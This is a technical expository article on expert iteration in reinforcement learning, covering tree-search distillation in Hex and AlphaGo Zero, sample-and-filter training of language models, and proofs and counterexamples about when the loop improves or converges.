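# Expert iteration and the assumptions behind its convergence

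## What expert iteration is and where its scores come from

Expert iteration is a machine-learning method in which a fast policy (a rule for choosing what to do) learns to imitate a slower, stronger version of itself. The fast policy, called the apprentice, is usually a neural network that proposes a move or an answer immediately. The expert combines the same network with extra computation, either a search through possible continuations or a large batch of attempts filtered by a test. In a step called distillation, training moves the apprentice towards the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then becomes part of a new expert, and the cycle repeats. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method under this name in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and used it to train a program to play the board game Hex. Researchers have since used versions of it to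 train Go programs, theorem provers and language models.

The loop is appealing because it doesn't need a teacher stronger than the learner, but most doubts about it arise for the same reason. The apprentice and expert share a network, so a mistake in the network can persist in both. Whether the loop keeps improving, stalls, or settles on something wrong depends largely on the scorer, which is whatever rates positions or answers for the expert.

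### States, policies and values in a small game

In a simple game, two players alternate removing one, two or three stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A state is the number of stones left and whose turn it is. An action is a legal removal. The terminal outcome is the result under the rules once the pile is empty, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the expected outcome from state s if play follows a given policy.

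A position's value depends on the policies the players follow. Suppose both players remove stones at random. Working back from the empty pile, we find that the player to move wins with probability 1 from one stone, 1/2 from two, 1/2 from three and 1/3 from four. From five stones, removing one leaves the opponent with four and so wins 2/3 of the time, while removing two or three wins half the time. Under perfect play, the four-stone pile is worth 0 to the player to move, rather than 1/3, because the opponent can answer any removal by taking all the remaining stones. The five-stone pile is therefore worth 1, since the player to move can remove one stone and leave four.

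### The loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber start from some initial apprentice, which may play at random, and add tree search to it to get the first expert. Each round then has five steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each sampled position.
3. The program stores the position with a target from the search, for instance the move that the expert prefers.
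4. A network trains on the stored pairs and becomes the new apprentice.
5. The new apprentice goes into the search, which makes a new expert.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games because those resemble the positions it will meet later. This helps with coverage, the extent to which the training data include the states that later policies and searches will reach. An online variant also keeps the data from earlier rounds. Without step 5, that variant reduces to DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which a fixed expert labels the states the learner visits.

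Anthony and colleagues say that the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. In each round, the expert's strength limits how strong the next apprentice can become, and imperfect imitation leaves the apprentice below that limit. The five steps don't guarantee a stronger expert or close imitation. A search with misleading scores can recommend worse moves than the network would without search, and a network can fail to reproduce what a good search found.

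Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go from random play. The first Hex paper, which had no value networks, came out after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before the journal published it. Silver and colleagues describe their algorithm as approximate policy iteration. Policy iteration is a classical procedure that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using that estimate to improve the policy. Their version is approximate because a network with limited capacity has to represent both the value estimate and the new policy. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, place expert iteration in the same family, but note that its improvement step looks several moves ahead instead of one, as in the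 textbook version. This connection matters because exact policy iteration has an improvement theorem, which raises the question of how much of the theorem still holds under the approximations.

### How a search becomes a training target

In games, the expert is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a position by running many simulations from it. The first Hex experiments used 10,000 simulations per move, and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600. Each simulation follows a path down a tree of positions that earlier simulations built. At every position, it chooses the move with the highest sum of average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the apprentice assigns higher probability, and it shrinks as the move is tried more often.

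The walk ends when it reaches a leaf, a position outside the tree, which the program then scores. The program can play the game out to the end with quick moves (a rollout) and use the result, or it can use a value network's estimate. It then backs the score up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the score in that move's average.

The search runs more simulations on moves with good average results, so the moves that look best get the most visits. Suppose 100 simulations from the five-stone pile make 70 visits to "take one", 20 to "take two" and 10 to "take three". Dividing each count by the total, n(s,a)/n(s), gives the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training then minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ target(a) · log π(a|s). An apprentice that gives each move probability 1/3 has a loss of about 1.10. The minimum loss, about 0.80, occurs when the apprentice's probabilities equal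 the visit fractions.

A cruder target keeps only the most visited move, which here would give (1, 0, 0). Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each kind of target. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit fractions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which means winning roughly 57% of games. Their explanation is that training on visit fractions penalises the network only lightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, so it can be more accurate where the choice matters more. The fractions also contain information about moves the expert did not choose, which the next search will use. AlphaGo Zero uses a parameter τ to adjust between the two targets, raising each count to the power 1/τ before normalising. With τ = 1/2 the example becomes about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), and as τ approaches zero all the weight goes to "take one".

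The 0.7 in the target is the share of simulations the search spent on that move, not the probability of winning. That share depends on the values at the leaves. If those values are bad, visits will accumulate on a bad move, and distillation will teach it as efficiently as it would a good one.

### Sampling and filtering with language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem can fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, and the terminal outcome is whether the final answer is correct. The expert often uses no tree search. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sample many complete answers to each problem, keep those that earn a reward of 1 rather than 0, fine-tune on them, and repeat. They map this directly onto expert iteration, where sampling and filtering build the expert and fine-tuning distills it.

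Let r(x,y) be 1 if the scorer accepts answer y to problem x, and 0 if not. The expert's distribution over answers is proportional to r(x,y) · π(y|x), which means it is the apprentice's distribution π with the rejected answers removed and the rest scaled up. If the apprentice solves a problem one time in five, all of the resulting expert's answers to it pass. But the expert gives no probability to an answer that the apprentice gives none, and a finite sample can also miss answers that are merely unlikely. If the apprentice solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 96 samples will contain no correct answer about 38% of the time, and the problem will then add nothing to that round's training data.

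*ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses expert iteration to shorten formal proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant whose compiler checks every step. In each round, the model samples four simplifications of each of about 145,000 proofs, and the compiler checks which are correct. The shortest correct version is paired with the old proof and added to the training set if it is at most 80% as long. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. Each round also fine-tunes the latest model, whereas Singh and colleagues go back to the original pretrained model every time to limit drift.

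### Where the scores come from

Descriptions of expert iteration tend to say that the expert "evaluates" positions or answers, and the word covers three quite different arrangements.

In the simplest form of expert iteration, every score is a true outcome or an average of true outcomes, with no learned estimate. The first Hex experts scored a leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. *ProofOptimizer* scores a proof by whether it compiles and how long it is. Such scores can still miss things of interest. Random rollouts from the four-stone pile still average 1/3, and a correct final answer to a word problem can follow from faulty reasoning.

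Other systems add a *fitted value*, a network's estimate of the outcome, which is repeatedly trained on real outcomes. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts, so its search relies on these estimates at every leaf except finished games. Its network is trained to predict both the visit fractions and the eventual winner of the game. In AlphaZero, the later version that also plays chess and shogi, the policy target is available as soon as the search ends, but the value target is available only once the game is over (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026). In theorem proving, Polu, Han and colleagues use a learned estimate of the remaining proof's length to guide the search, but they take new proof steps for training only from proofs that Lean accepts (*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, 2022).

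The scores can be only loosely tied to true outcomes. AlphaGo Zero resigns when its own value estimates indicate that it will lose, so a learned estimate decides some of the results on which the network trains. To limit the resulting errors, Silver and colleagues play 10% of games to the end and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations occur in games that could have been won. Polu and colleagues label every goal that the search visited but did not prove as having an infinitely long proof, although some of those goals may be provable. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general statement of the loop in which the value target may be an observed result, the search's own estimate or a bootstrapped estimate, which relies on the network's value for a later state.

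Scores can also come from a *stand-in*, a learned model whose score replaces the outcome. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran expert iteration with several selection rules on the same grade-school problems. One rule keeps solutions whose final answer matches the reference answer. Another keeps, out of 96 solutions generated per problem, the one that an outcome reward model scores highest, even if its answer is wrong.

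A stand-in and a fitted value are easy to confuse because both can be trained on true outcomes. The outcome reward model learns from whether each sampled solution reached the right answer, and AlphaGo Zero's value estimate learns from who won each game. They differ in whether the network's score is checked against the true outcome once a solution or game is finished. If AlphaGo Zero misjudges a Go position and self-play continues from there to the end, the rules determine the winner, and the next round of training adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. If the reward model gives its top score to a wrong solution, that solution enters the training set as an example to imitate.

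In the stone game, suppose a network wrongly values the four-stone pile at 0.9 for the player to move. The search from five stones will then avoid "take one", the only winning move. With a fitted value, any game that passes through four stones continues to the last stone, and its result lowers the estimate. The error can persist if no game reaches four stones. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise at the root of each search partly to give every move some chance of being tried. With a stand-in, the program stops at four stones and records 0.9 as the result, so more games of this kind reinforce the error.

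Some systems fall between these cases. In some runs, Uesato and colleagues retrain the reward model on fresh true labels after every round, so outcomes affect later scores. In others, they keep the reward model fixed. In the simplest method of *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a single model writes and judges the answers. The procedure asks for several verdicts on each answer and accepts it only if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold. This averages out random errors in judgment, but a wrong answer that the model consistently judges correct will still pass. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal program specifications, compiles each output and also submits it to a judge. The compiler check is exact, but the combined test is only as reliable as the judge.

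### What "convergence" can mean

The weakest sense is that each round is no worse than the last. DeepMind (2017) made this type of claim in writing that AlphaGo Zero's performance rose by a small amount in each iteration. The training procedure partly enforced this, because a new network began generating games only after it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. A new network of equal strength would pass that test by luck about one time in fifty. The test also used only one opponent, so a network that beat its predecessor could still lose to an older one. Policy improvement in the strict sense is a stronger condition, which requires the new policy's true value to be at least as high as the old policy's in every state.

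It also matters which quantity never decreases. Singh and colleagues show that a lower bound on the log-probability of an accepted answer never decreases if the filtering and fitting steps are exact. Finite samples and early-stopped fine-tuning make these steps inexact, and in their experiments the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Polu and colleagues plot, among other measures, the share of statements proved in any round so far, which, as they point out, cannot decrease even if the model gets worse.

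Convergence can also mean that the policy stops changing, which can happen even when it plays badly. If an apprentice gives "take one" no probability and the search never tries moves of probability zero, both can keep choosing a losing move from five stones indefinitely. Conversely, a policy can shift among the three moves from four stones forever without changing its value, because all three lose against perfect play.

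Most readers probably understand convergence in its strongest sense, that the policy approaches the optimum. Neither steady improvement nor a flat training curve establishes this, because the gains can shrink towards a level below the best possible. In the stone game, one can compute the optimum and check. Nobody can do this on a full-sized Go board, and ratings from matches between programs measure their strength relative to one another, not their distance from perfect play. When a learned model's score stands in for the true outcome, "optimum" can refer to either. The loop could then improve every round and settle on the policy that the learned model scores highest, yet that policy could still do badly by the true outcome.

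## Proofs of improvement when every score is exact

In the ideal version of expert iteration, the expert uses the true value of every action under the apprentice's policy, and the new apprentice copies the expert perfectly. The policy then never gets worse from one iteration to the next, and on a finite problem it eventually becomes optimal. Actual programs meet only some of these conditions. Their policies can get worse even when every score is exact, because the apprentice copies the expert incompletely or the search leaves some actions untried.

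### The policy improvement theorem

Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected outcome of taking action a in state s and following the apprentice π from then on. A one-step expert compares these values and picks a better action wherever there is one, so its policy π′ satisfies

Σ_a π′(a|s) · Q^π(s,a) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s.

By the policy improvement theorem, any π′ that meets this condition has V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state. The proof replaces π with π′ one move at a time. Using π′ for the first move and π afterwards gives at least V^π(s), by assumption. Using π′ for the second move as well can't lower the result, because the condition also holds in whatever state the first move led to. The same holds for every later move, so in a game that must end, π′ eventually makes all the moves. If the problem never ends, discounting a reward t steps away by γ^t, for some γ below 1, makes the contribution of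 the moves still made with π shrink to zero.

Exact policy iteration repeats this step, switching to the best action wherever that is a strict improvement. Every round that changes anything produces a strictly better policy, so no policy recurs. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies (the five-stone game has 54), so the procedure must stop. When it stops, no action in any state is better than the one the policy chooses. Every other policy then satisfies the theorem's condition with the inequality reversed, and the same move-by-move argument shows that none of them does better from any state. So the procedure can't stop at a policy that is only locally best.

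One round starting from random play solves the stone game. Taking all the stones wins from two or three, and taking one already has the highest value from five. But the theorem treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, and in self-play the opponent improves too. Against the old random player, the new policy can win from four stones 2/3 of the time by taking one, up from 1/3. Against a copy of itself, it never wins from four, so the position's value in self-play has fallen from 1/3 to 0 even though the policy is now perfect.

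For games that must end, convergence still follows from a different argument. After one exact round, both players choose correctly wherever every move ends the game. After two rounds, they choose correctly in positions at most two moves from the end, because the values of the positions one move later are now correct. Each further round extends this by one move, until it reaches the opening. The number of rounds needed is at most the length of the longest game. The argument requires the expert to evaluate every position, which is impossible in practice for Go.

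### Searching deeper

An expert with lookahead depth h picks the first move of the best h-step plan and scores the leaves by V^π. Suppose that the search is exhaustive and the leaf values are exact. Let V_k(s) be the best result from s if one chooses k moves freely and then hands over to π. Extra freedom can't hurt, since one can always choose what π would have chosen, so V^π ≤ V_1 ≤ V_2 and so on. The expert's move achieves V_h(s) if play from the next state is worth V_{h−1}. Because V_h is at least V_{h−1}, the earlier argument applies with V_{h−1} in place of V^π, and it gives

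V^expert ≥ V_h ≥ V^π.

An expert that searches afresh at every move does at least as well as its search predicts. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) also show, in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, that the expert is strictly better than the current policy π in at least one state unless π is already optimal. Deeper search also strengthens the guarantee for each round. In a discounted problem, each exact round multiplies the largest gap to the optimum by at most γ^h, where h is the search depth. For γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 with one-step search and about 0.59 with a depth of five.

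The expert is guaranteed to be at least as good as the policy whose exact values are used at the leaves. If that policy is random play, the expert may still be worse than the apprentice.

### Dual Policy Iteration

These results concern the expert. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analysed the whole two-policy loop, with the Hex program and AlphaGo Zero as their motivating cases. They work with costs, so a lower total J is better. Their main tool is an identity for the difference between any two policies π and η:

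J(π) − J(η) = E[A^η(s,a)] / (1−γ).

Here A^η(s,a) is the extra cost of taking action a once, instead of following η throughout. The average runs over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there. That makes the identity awkward to use for a policy that does not exist yet, because nobody has data on where it will go. The method therefore limits how far each policy may move in a round:

1. The expert η_n is the lowest-cost policy whose action probabilities differ from those of the apprentice π_n by at most α, on average over the states that π_n visits.
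2. The new apprentice π_{n+1} minimises the average of A^{η_n} over those same states, and may differ from π_n by at most β.

The imitation step weights each mistake by how much it worsens the outcome, whereas plain imitation counts all disagreements with the expert equally. When α = 0, the method does no search and reduces to conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm that mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one each round.

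The paper's Theorem 4.1 bounds the change in the apprentice's cost:

J(π_{n+1}) − J(π_n) ≤ βε/(1−γ)² − |A_n(π_{n+1})|/(1−γ) − Δ_n(α).

The last term, Δ_n(α), is the expert's gain over the old apprentice, which comes from search. In the middle term, A_n(π_{n+1}) is the new apprentice's average extra cost relative to the expert, measured on the old apprentice's states. If it is negative, the new apprentice has improved on the expert. The first term is a penalty for the shift in states, since the new apprentice will visit states that were rare in its training data. The penalty grows with β and with ε, the largest magnitude of the average extra cost in any single state. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the other two terms add up to more than 0.5.

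The absolute value is correct only if A_n is zero or negative. Sun and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the new apprentice could equal the expert, but the limit β can rule that out. If β = 0, the apprentice doesn't move and its cost doesn't change. The penalty vanishes, yet the bound as written still implies an improvement of at least Δ_n(α). Replacing −|A_n| with +A_n removes the contradiction, because the unchanged apprentice's shortfall relative to the expert exactly cancels the expert's gain. The stated form is safe when β is at least α and the network can represent the expert. But then a small penalty requires a small β, and therefore a small α, which keeps the expert close to the apprentice. Neither the Hex program nor AlphaGo Zero, as described in its paper, imposes explicit limits of this kind.

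A further result covers what happens when progress runs out. If both gains have fallen below some ξ, the expert's cost exceeds the optimum by at most

C · [ξ/(β(1−γ)²) + ξ/(β(1−γ))],

provided that some available policy picks the best action in the states visited. C is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often episodes start there. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and ξ = 0.001, the bound is 1.1 when C is 1 and 110 when C is 100. A flat training curve therefore indicates a good policy only if the starting states cover the places where an optimal policy would go.

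The penalty for shifted states is there because such shifts can make training diverge. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2017) gives an example in which repeated imitation of a fixed expert diverges even though every cost is exact. The learner chooses one number x and uses it for two actions in a row. The first action moves the system to θx, and the second should match that position, so x = 0 is perfect. After each round, the learner refits x to the expert's answers on all the positions met so far. With θ = 10 and a start at x = 1, the sequence is 1, 10, 55, 220, and the cost rises every time. In general, θ measures how sharply the visited states respond to a change of policy. Cheng and Boots prove that under smoothness and convexity conditions the sequence converges whenever θ is below 1. The older guarantee for such methods was that a good policy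 exists somewhere in the sequence, and in this example that policy is the first one.

Sun and colleagues also write that the expert in both motivating programs, AlphaGo Zero and Anthony and colleagues' Hex player, searches to a fixed depth and then rolls out the apprentice, and that this ensures a better expert. The deeper-search proof supports a guarantee for that design when leaf values are exact, but neither program uses that design. AlphaGo Zero uses its network in place of rollouts. Silver and colleagues train that network on the winners of games in which the search chose the moves, so it estimates the value of the search's policy rather than the apprentice's. The first Hex experiments did use rollouts, but with uniformly random moves. Anthony and colleagues later added a value network trained on the apprentice's own games, which is closer to the theorem's condition, but they averaged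 its estimate with the random rollouts.

The experts could still be stronger than their apprentices. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, a gap at which the raw network would lose almost every game. Silver and colleagues claim only that the search "may therefore be viewed as" a policy improvement operator, since it usually selects much stronger moves. Their claim describes typical positions, but the theorem requires the condition to hold in every position.

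### Copying part of a plan

Suppose now that the expert is flawless but the apprentice copies it incompletely. In a problem with two states, a safe move in the first state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a risky move leads to the second state. In the second state, the apprentice's usual move gives a reward of 0 and another move gives 10. The apprentice always plays safe, so its value is 1. A two-step search, in which every value is exact, finds the plan worth 10 and recommends changing both moves.

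Training then shifts a fraction α of the apprentice's probability to the expert's choice in each state. The apprentice collects 1 with probability 1 − α, and it collects 10 only when it makes both changes, with probability α². Its value becomes

1 − α + 10α²,

which is below 1 for every α between 0 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.975, at α = 0.05. A shift of 0.2 gives 1.2, and a complete shift gives 10.

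A one-step expert avoids the dip. Under the apprentice's current policy, the risky move is worth 0, so this expert recommends a change only in the second state. Once the apprentice plays the better second move more than a tenth of the time, the risky move is worth more than 1, and the expert starts to recommend it.

Efroni and colleagues prove that the contrast holds in general. Mixing in any fraction of a one-step expert is safe in every problem. The theorem's condition is an average over actions, and the old policy satisfies it with equality, so any blend of the old policy and the expert also satisfies it. For a search of depth two or more, only α = 1 is safe in every problem. They also treat experts that blend all depths, with a parameter κ that runs from 0 (one step) to 1 (unlimited depth). Mixing in one of these experts is safe in every problem exactly when α is at least κ.

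Their own counterexample is a tightrope problem in which an agent can stay off the rope for a reward of 0 or step onto it. Once on the rope, it can walk across and receive 1 per step forever, or hesitate, fall and lose c per step forever. Suppose the apprentice mixes the confident walker's policy, with weight α, and a policy that stays off but would hesitate if placed on the rope. The mixture does worse than staying off whenever c exceeds α/(1−α). With c = 9, this is true even at α = 0.89, so large updates toward the better policy can also do harm.

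The two-state example also shows how the terms in Dual Policy Iteration's accounting add up, with α in place of β. The expert's value is 9 higher than the old apprentice's. The new apprentice falls short of the expert by 9(1−α) in the first state, and its visits to the second state, where the old apprentice never went, lower its value by another 10α(1−α). The net change is −α + 10α², as computed above. For small α, the shortfall in the first state cancels nearly all of the expert's gain, and the loss from the second state is larger than what remains.

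The drop in value can be temporary. If the apprentice shifts 5% of its remaining probability every round, its value goes from 1 to 0.975, then about 0.998, then 1.06, and eventually approaches 10. A rule that kept an apprentice only if it scored at least as well as its predecessor would reject the first step and leave the value at 1 forever. Efroni and colleagues left open whether updates that sometimes lower the value still converge in general. Their remedy is a cautious update, which adopts the deep search's action in a state only if taking that action and then following the current policy is at least as good as following the current policy from the start. Otherwise, it uses the one-step choice. They prove that an online version converges to the optimum, assuming that it can sample every state.

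It is hard to judge how much this matters in practice. A sacrifice in chess has this structure, since the first move is bad without the follow-up. But in AlphaGo Zero the search plays the training games and would usually find the follow-up when it was needed, which probably limits the harm. A neural network also does not shift by the same fraction in every state.

### Visit counts as a training target

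The visit shares on which AlphaZero-style programs train come from a hand-designed selection formula. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Among all distributions y over the moves, find the one that maximises

Σ_a q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π, y),

where q(a) is the search's value for each move. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when y equals the apprentice's policy π and grows as the two move apart. The solution therefore trades higher value against staying near the apprentice. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a longer search relies more on its own values.

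The exact solution is λ · π(a)/(k − q(a)), where k makes the probabilities sum to one. For the five-stone pile under random play, the action values are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2. The solution is about (0.69, 0.155, 0.155) with λ = 0.1 and about (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) with λ = 0.01. It meets the condition of the policy improvement theorem whenever q holds the apprentice's true action values. The apprentice's own policy has no divergence penalty, so the policy that maximizes expected value minus the penalty must have at least as high an expected value.

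The visit shares only approach this solution. Each simulation adds one visit to the move that would raise the objective fastest. If the target stayed fixed during the search, each move's share would be within (|A|−1)/(|A|+N) of the solution, where |A| is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. With 18 moves, that bound is 0.25 after 50 simulations. After five it is 0.74, which barely constrains the shares. Grill and colleagues say short searches produce poor targets because a newly discovered good move needs many more visits before its share reflects the discovery, a ratio of small whole numbers is coarse, and some moves get no visits.

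They tested the idea by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with eight runs per setting, the modified program learned faster and reached a much higher final score at five simulations per move. From about 24 simulations the two programs scored about the same, and at 50 the modified one was only marginally ahead. At five simulations, most of the benefit came from using the exact solution as the training target. At 50, most of it came from using that solution to choose moves inside the search, where the deeper positions still receive few visits. A simulated running task with 30 effective actions showed the same pattern. The team had tuned the settings for the unmodified program, which makes the comparison somewhat conservative. Because MuZero's values come from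 a learned model, the experiments don't test the theorem's premise of exact values.

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) showed in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that short searches can make the apprentice worse. Suppose three actions have true values 0, 0 and 1, and the apprentice chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions and then takes the better one gets 0. AlphaZero's selection rule, without its added noise, tries the same two actions, and the resulting target (0.5, 0.5, 0) trains the apprentice never to choose the good action. Under the same rule, the third simulation returns to the first action and the fourth tries the good one, which makes the target (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with a value of 0.25. Random noise at the root may lead the search to try the good action sooner, but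 it does not guarantee improvement, since it can also make an optimal policy worse.

Their repair draws a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution for each action and adds it to the logarithm of the apprentice's probability. The action with the highest sum is an ordinary random draw from π, and the top n are n draws without replacement. The program evaluates those n actions and picks the one that maximises

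g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)),

where σ is any increasing function. Adding σ(q) can move the choice away from the action that π would have drawn only if the new action has an equal or higher value. That holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it holds on average, and the search can't do worse than the apprentice. In the three-action example, two draws without replacement include the good action about 49% of the time. With a steep σ, the expected value rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

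The training target changes too. It is proportional to π(a) · exp(σ(q(a))), with q(a) set to the apprentice's average value for actions the search never visited. Relative to these unvisited actions, visited actions with above-average values gain weight and those with below-average values lose it, so the expected value can't fall. If two simulations have found only the two worthless actions, the third becomes more likely even though the search never visited it. With σ(q) = 5q, its probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.4.

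Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and evaluated all of them with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and the Gumbel version again learned with two. With 400 simulations on full-sized Go and on chess, the Gumbel version was about as good as MuZero or better, which is consistent with the fault lying in short searches. The 9×9 Go comparisons rest on two runs each, though chance is an unlikely explanation for a program not learning at all. On another Atari game, Beam Rider, performance dropped when σ was so steep that the values overrode the apprentice's preferences. Danihelka and colleagues link this to the game being only partly observable, a setting where the apprentice's preferences carry useful information.

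Both proofs concern a single decision and assume that the action values are correct. If q(a) is the value of a move when the apprentice plays on afterwards, the policy improvement theorem extends the gain from one decision to the whole policy. But a deep search usually returns the value of a move followed by the best play the search finds. In the two-state example, that value is 10 for the risky move, which is accurate if the rest of the plan is followed. Either method would therefore shift probability towards the risky move, and an apprentice that had not yet learned the second half of the plan could still lose.

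### Filtering as conditioning on acceptance

Some action sets are too large to search in full with any compute budget. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework for improving a policy using sampled subsets of these actions. A language model's possible answers are an extreme example of such a set. The sample-and-filter form of expert iteration handles them with a simpler update that has its own proof.

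Fix a problem x, and let p be the apprentice's pass rate, the total probability that π(y|x) gives to answers the scorer accepts. The expert's distribution is then

q(y|x) = r(x,y) · π(y|x) / p.

By Bayes' rule this is the apprentice's distribution conditioned on acceptance. Fine-tuning then looks for a new policy π′ that gives these answers a higher average log-probability. The new pass rate p′ satisfies

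log(p′/p) ≥ Σ_y q(y|x) · log(π′(y|x)/π(y|x)),

because p′/p is at least the average of π′/π under q, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the accepted answers at all, the right-hand side is positive, so the pass rate must rise.

Filtering answers and then fine-tuning on the accepted ones is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. The method alternates between working out how the hidden part is distributed under the current model and refitting the model to that distribution. Here the observed fact is that an answer was accepted, and the hidden part is the answer itself. Filtering carries out the first step and fine-tuning the second.

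If a model could store a separate distribution for every problem, one exact round would raise every positive pass rate to 100%, and later rounds would change nothing. When many problems share one network, the guarantee covers only a total or average across problems. If every problem counts equally in training, the sum of the log pass rates can't fall. If the program pools all accepted answers, so that easier problems contribute more of them, the average pass rate can't fall (this follows from the inequality above, since log u is at most u − 1). The pass rate on an individual problem can still fall in both cases. For example, of two problems that start at 50%, one may rise to 90% while the other drops to 30%. These results also assume exact averages, as they would be with unlimited samples.

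The apprentice can copy any fraction of the update from conditioning on acceptance without lowering its pass rate. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each next word by V(after the word)/V(before it), where V is the apprentice's own chance of finishing with an accepted answer. If two openings are equally likely and lead to success 50% and 10% of the time, V is 0.3 before the choice, and the better opening's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Because V measures the apprentice's own continuations, the update behaves like the one-step expert and not like the deep search.

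Conditioning on acceptance doesn't change the relative probabilities of the accepted answers. For example, if a model gives 1% probability to a sound proof of the right number, 19% to a lucky guess at it, and 80% to wrong numbers, then filtering on the final number removes the wrong numbers and leaves the sound proof at 5% and the lucky guess at 95%. The pass rate rises to 100%, but the lucky guess is still 19 times as likely as the sound proof.

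The update also cannot create an answer that the apprentice never gives. If π(y|x) is zero, then q(y|x) is zero, regardless of how y would score. If every acceptable answer has probability zero, then p is zero, the division is undefined, and the problem supplies no training data. The regularised solution that Grill and colleagues found in tree search has the same limitation, because it is also proportional to π. That solution is closely related to the filter. Reversing the order of the two policies in the divergence gives a solution proportional to π(a) · exp(q(a)/λ), which becomes the filter if the scores q(a) are 0 or 1 and λ shrinks to zero. The exact one-step expert does not have this limitation, because it evaluates every action, including those that the apprentice would never take.

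A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero at the start, but training on finite samples can do so. If a correct but uncommon answer isn't sampled in some round, a perfect fit to that round's data gives it probability zero, and no later round can bring it back. In practice a network doesn't fit the data perfectly, and training on other problems may make the missing answer more likely. That gain would come from how the network generalises, and the proof makes no assumptions about generalisation.

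## Proofs of convergence when the value is learned but the outcomes are true

In the proofs above, the expert has correct scores. A Go or chess program starts with a value network that is wrong for almost every position, and the only scores guaranteed to be correct are the results of finished games. In a small enough game, those results are sufficient to correct every other value.

### Working back from the end of the game

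Take a two-player game in which no position can recur, every sequence of moves ends, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let the height of a position be the number of moves in the longest game that can still follow it, so finished positions have height 0. A table V_0 starts with arbitrary numbers for the unfinished positions. In each round the expert looks one move ahead from every position, and the table stores what it finds:

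V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [1 − V_k(s_a)].

Here s_a is the position after move a. The opponent moves next, so a high value at s_a is bad for the player at s. For finished positions, the expert always uses the result given by the rules.

The layer-by-layer argument given earlier for exact self-play also applies to the stored values. After k rounds, the table is correct at every position of height k or less. The rules determine the values at height 0, and round k + 1 computes each value at height k + 1 as a maximum over values that are already correct. An expert that searches exhaustively to depth h corrects h layers per round, so a game of at most N moves needs at most N/h rounds, rounded up.

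In the five-stone game, suppose the table starts with 0.9 for every pile. The first round gives the correct value of 1 for one, two and three stones, and 0.1 for four and five. The second round corrects the four-stone pile to 0 and moves the five-stone pile to 0.9. The third gives the five-stone pile its correct value of 1. The proof's upper bound is five rounds, because the longest game, in which players remove one stone at a time, lasts five moves.

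This proof uses true outcomes only at height 0, where the game is finished. The induction carries the values at those positions back to the opening, whatever they are. If a learned model scored the finished positions instead, the same proof would show convergence to perfect play in the game defined by the model's scores.

The induction also works if the value targets are the winners of finished games, as in AlphaGo Zero. Suppose the stored values are correct up to height k and the program plays a game from a position of height k + 1. Its search compares correct values and picks a best move, as it does for every later move by either side. The winner is therefore the player who would win under perfect play, so the recorded result is the correct value of the starting position. Random exploratory moves weaken this step, because a blunder can change the winner.

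The proof also assumes exact fitting and full coverage. If each fit can leave the stored value off by up to ε, the errors add up from layer to layer. In a game of 200 moves with ε = 0.01 and one-step search, the error at the opening could reach 2, which is more than the full range of possible values. Searching 20 moves deep lowers that bound to 0.1. The coverage assumption is harder to relax, because a position that the expert never evaluates keeps its initial value, and the error passes back to any position whose best line runs through it.

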